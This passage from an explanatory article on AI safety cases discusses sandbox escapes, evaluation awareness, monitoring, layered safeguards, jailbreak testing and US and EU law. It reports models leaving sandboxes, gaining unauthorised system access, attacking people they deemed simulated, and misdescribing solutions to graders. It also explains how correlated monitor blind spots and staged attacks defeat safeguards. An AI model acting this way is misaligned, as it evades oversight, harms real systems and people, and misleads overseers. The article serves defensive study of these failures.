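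A thirteenfold drop is too large to be luck if the test had more than a few dozen scenarios. But the 3.1% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, since most real sandboxes are presumably harder to leave. The result also doesn't support a claim that the model never leaves its sandbox, since a company that ran 1,000 similar jobs in equally weak sandboxes should expect it to happen about 31 times.

The UK's AISI separately tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion of being tested could therefore explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%. In the anti-scheming study of o3, by contrast, remarks about testing were rare enough to limit how much of the improvement they could explain.

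The 96% comes from a different test, and the rate in Siren may be lower. But awareness of a test influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, and even at that rate, suspicion could explain the whole drop. cheema reports corresponding figures of 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. If it considers this equally often during ordinary work, its suspicion can't explain a difference between its behaviour in tests and in use. To know how well the model can tell tests from real tasks, an auditor would also need to know how often it considers this possibility during real tasks.

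A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

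The two figures support the claim that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to misuse a weak sandbox in scenarios like Anthropic's. They don't show how much of that restraint would remain if Mythos 5.2 were sure nobody was testing it. They also have little effect on the overall risk rating. Anthropic had already rated the risk as low in August, when the argument covered Mythos 5, so models that scored 39% and 3.1% got the same rating. The rating must therefore depend heavily on the other claims, especially those about safeguards.

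### Protecting the system around the model

A developer can accept that a model sometimes fails and build a system in which its failures do little harm. An agent that has no access to passwords can't leak them, whether or not it is aligned. The developer then has to show in the safety case that the restrictions work, which is often easier than showing that the model is aligned.

Anthropic already relies on adversarial robustness when it decides who may use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The same model therefore needs a separate safety case for each release. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considers its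 safeguards just as robust. Checking that they are as robust requires adversarial testing, although ordinary traffic is enough to measure the fall in blocked requests.

Simple changes to a model's setup can have large effects. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting weak points, and checking each action before it ran. With such measures, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. A 96% reduction would mean that a model that did so in 25% of cases would now do so in 1%.

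The UK institute also changed its systems after the incident with Mythos 5, in ways that did not require a better-behaved model. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

Restrictions make agents less useful. An agent with no network access can't look anything up online, and one that needs approval for every command is slow. Developers therefore often give agents broad access and use monitors that can trigger an automatic block or human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes. The monitor is typically another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many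 of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Human reviewers can also be misled. When peralice skimmed transcripts of Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the flags looked like false alarms. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code.

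A safety case that relies on monitoring also needs adversarial tests of the whole monitoring system, because a strong component is little help if the agent can act where it isn't monitored. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added a clarification that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

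### When layers fail together

The usual argument for several safeguards is that each one catches some of what the others miss. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and that their misses are independent. An action gets past both with probability

$$0.1\times 0.1 = 0.01$$

so together they miss 1%. A third such layer would lower this to 0.1%.

Now suppose that a share *c* of dangerous actions gets past every layer, perhaps because all the monitors believe the same false excuse. Each layer still misses 10% overall, and its remaining misses are independent. With *k* layers, the share that gets through is

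$$c+(1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^{k}$$

| Share that beats every layer | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

If all the layers miss the same 5% of actions, the second layer removes less than half of the remaining risk and the third removes almost nothing. An adversary who always chooses actions from that 5% succeeds every time, however many layers there are. Measuring each layer's average miss rate separately would not reveal this shared weakness.

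In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

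In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. If all seven techniques failed under the same conditions, using them together would be no safer than using one. Overlapping weaknesses are a reason to combine different kinds of safeguards, such as a language model that reads transcripts and a network rule that blocks all outside connections, because an excuse that might persuade the model has no effect on the network rule.

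How the layers are arranged also matters. If each of two monitors catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks, the pair misses 1% only if both check every action and either can stop it. To save money, developers often run an expensive monitor only on the actions a cheap one flags. The pair then catches 81% and misses 19%, almost twice what a single monitor would miss.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and they shared a weakness. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet after they had been told they had no internet access.

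Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

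Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, although the researchers already knew what those looked like. Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours, so automation was unavoidable. But a Claude reviewer may accept a bad justification for the same reason that another Claude model produced it. Having people reread a random sample, including some transcripts that the first stage rejected, would help measure that shared weakness.

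### How long outside testers need

Outside organisations also attack the safeguards directly. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, from FAR.AI and its collaborators, built a pipeline like those AI companies use, with one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. Their first attacks never succeeded on a set of questions about catastrophic misuse. They then found a way past each component in turn and combined the results into an attack that succeeded 71% of the time. A version prepared without access to the target pipeline succeeded 33% of the time.

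Even when the layers are independent, multiplying their failure rates overstates how well they resist a staged attack. If one random attempt in ten gets past each of two layers, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt can work on one layer at a time, needing about ten attempts for each, or 20 in total, provided the two solutions still work when combined. Developers can make the staged attack harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

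The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to the government's December 2025 summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for a later one, about 40 times as long. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, and the level of protection varied between companies.

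A fortyfold increase in the time an attack takes is real progress, and it gives a company more time to notice an attacker and close the account. But if the earlier attack took ten minutes, forty times as long is less than seven hours, which wouldn't deter anyone planning a biological attack. And once one person publishes the jailbreak, nobody else has to spend that time. The time also depends on who is testing. Anthropic's latest classifier system withstood far more hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, but the attackers were different people working under different rules. A safety case should therefore include the testers' skill and access along with their hours.

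### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit requirement for adversarial testing. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The law lets developers choose the adversary and the budget.

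Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They also commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published safety case some legal weight.

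Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. But the definition excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Companies therefore don't have to report every successful audit, but they also don't have to report the strongest warning an audit can produce as an incident.

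New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In a legal setting, an audit usually means checking whether a company did what it promised rather than searching a model for failures. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without checking whether those tests would have caught a planted flaw. How much the Illinois audits reveal about the models will therefore depend largely on whether auditors try to break the safeguards themselves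 or only inspect the records.
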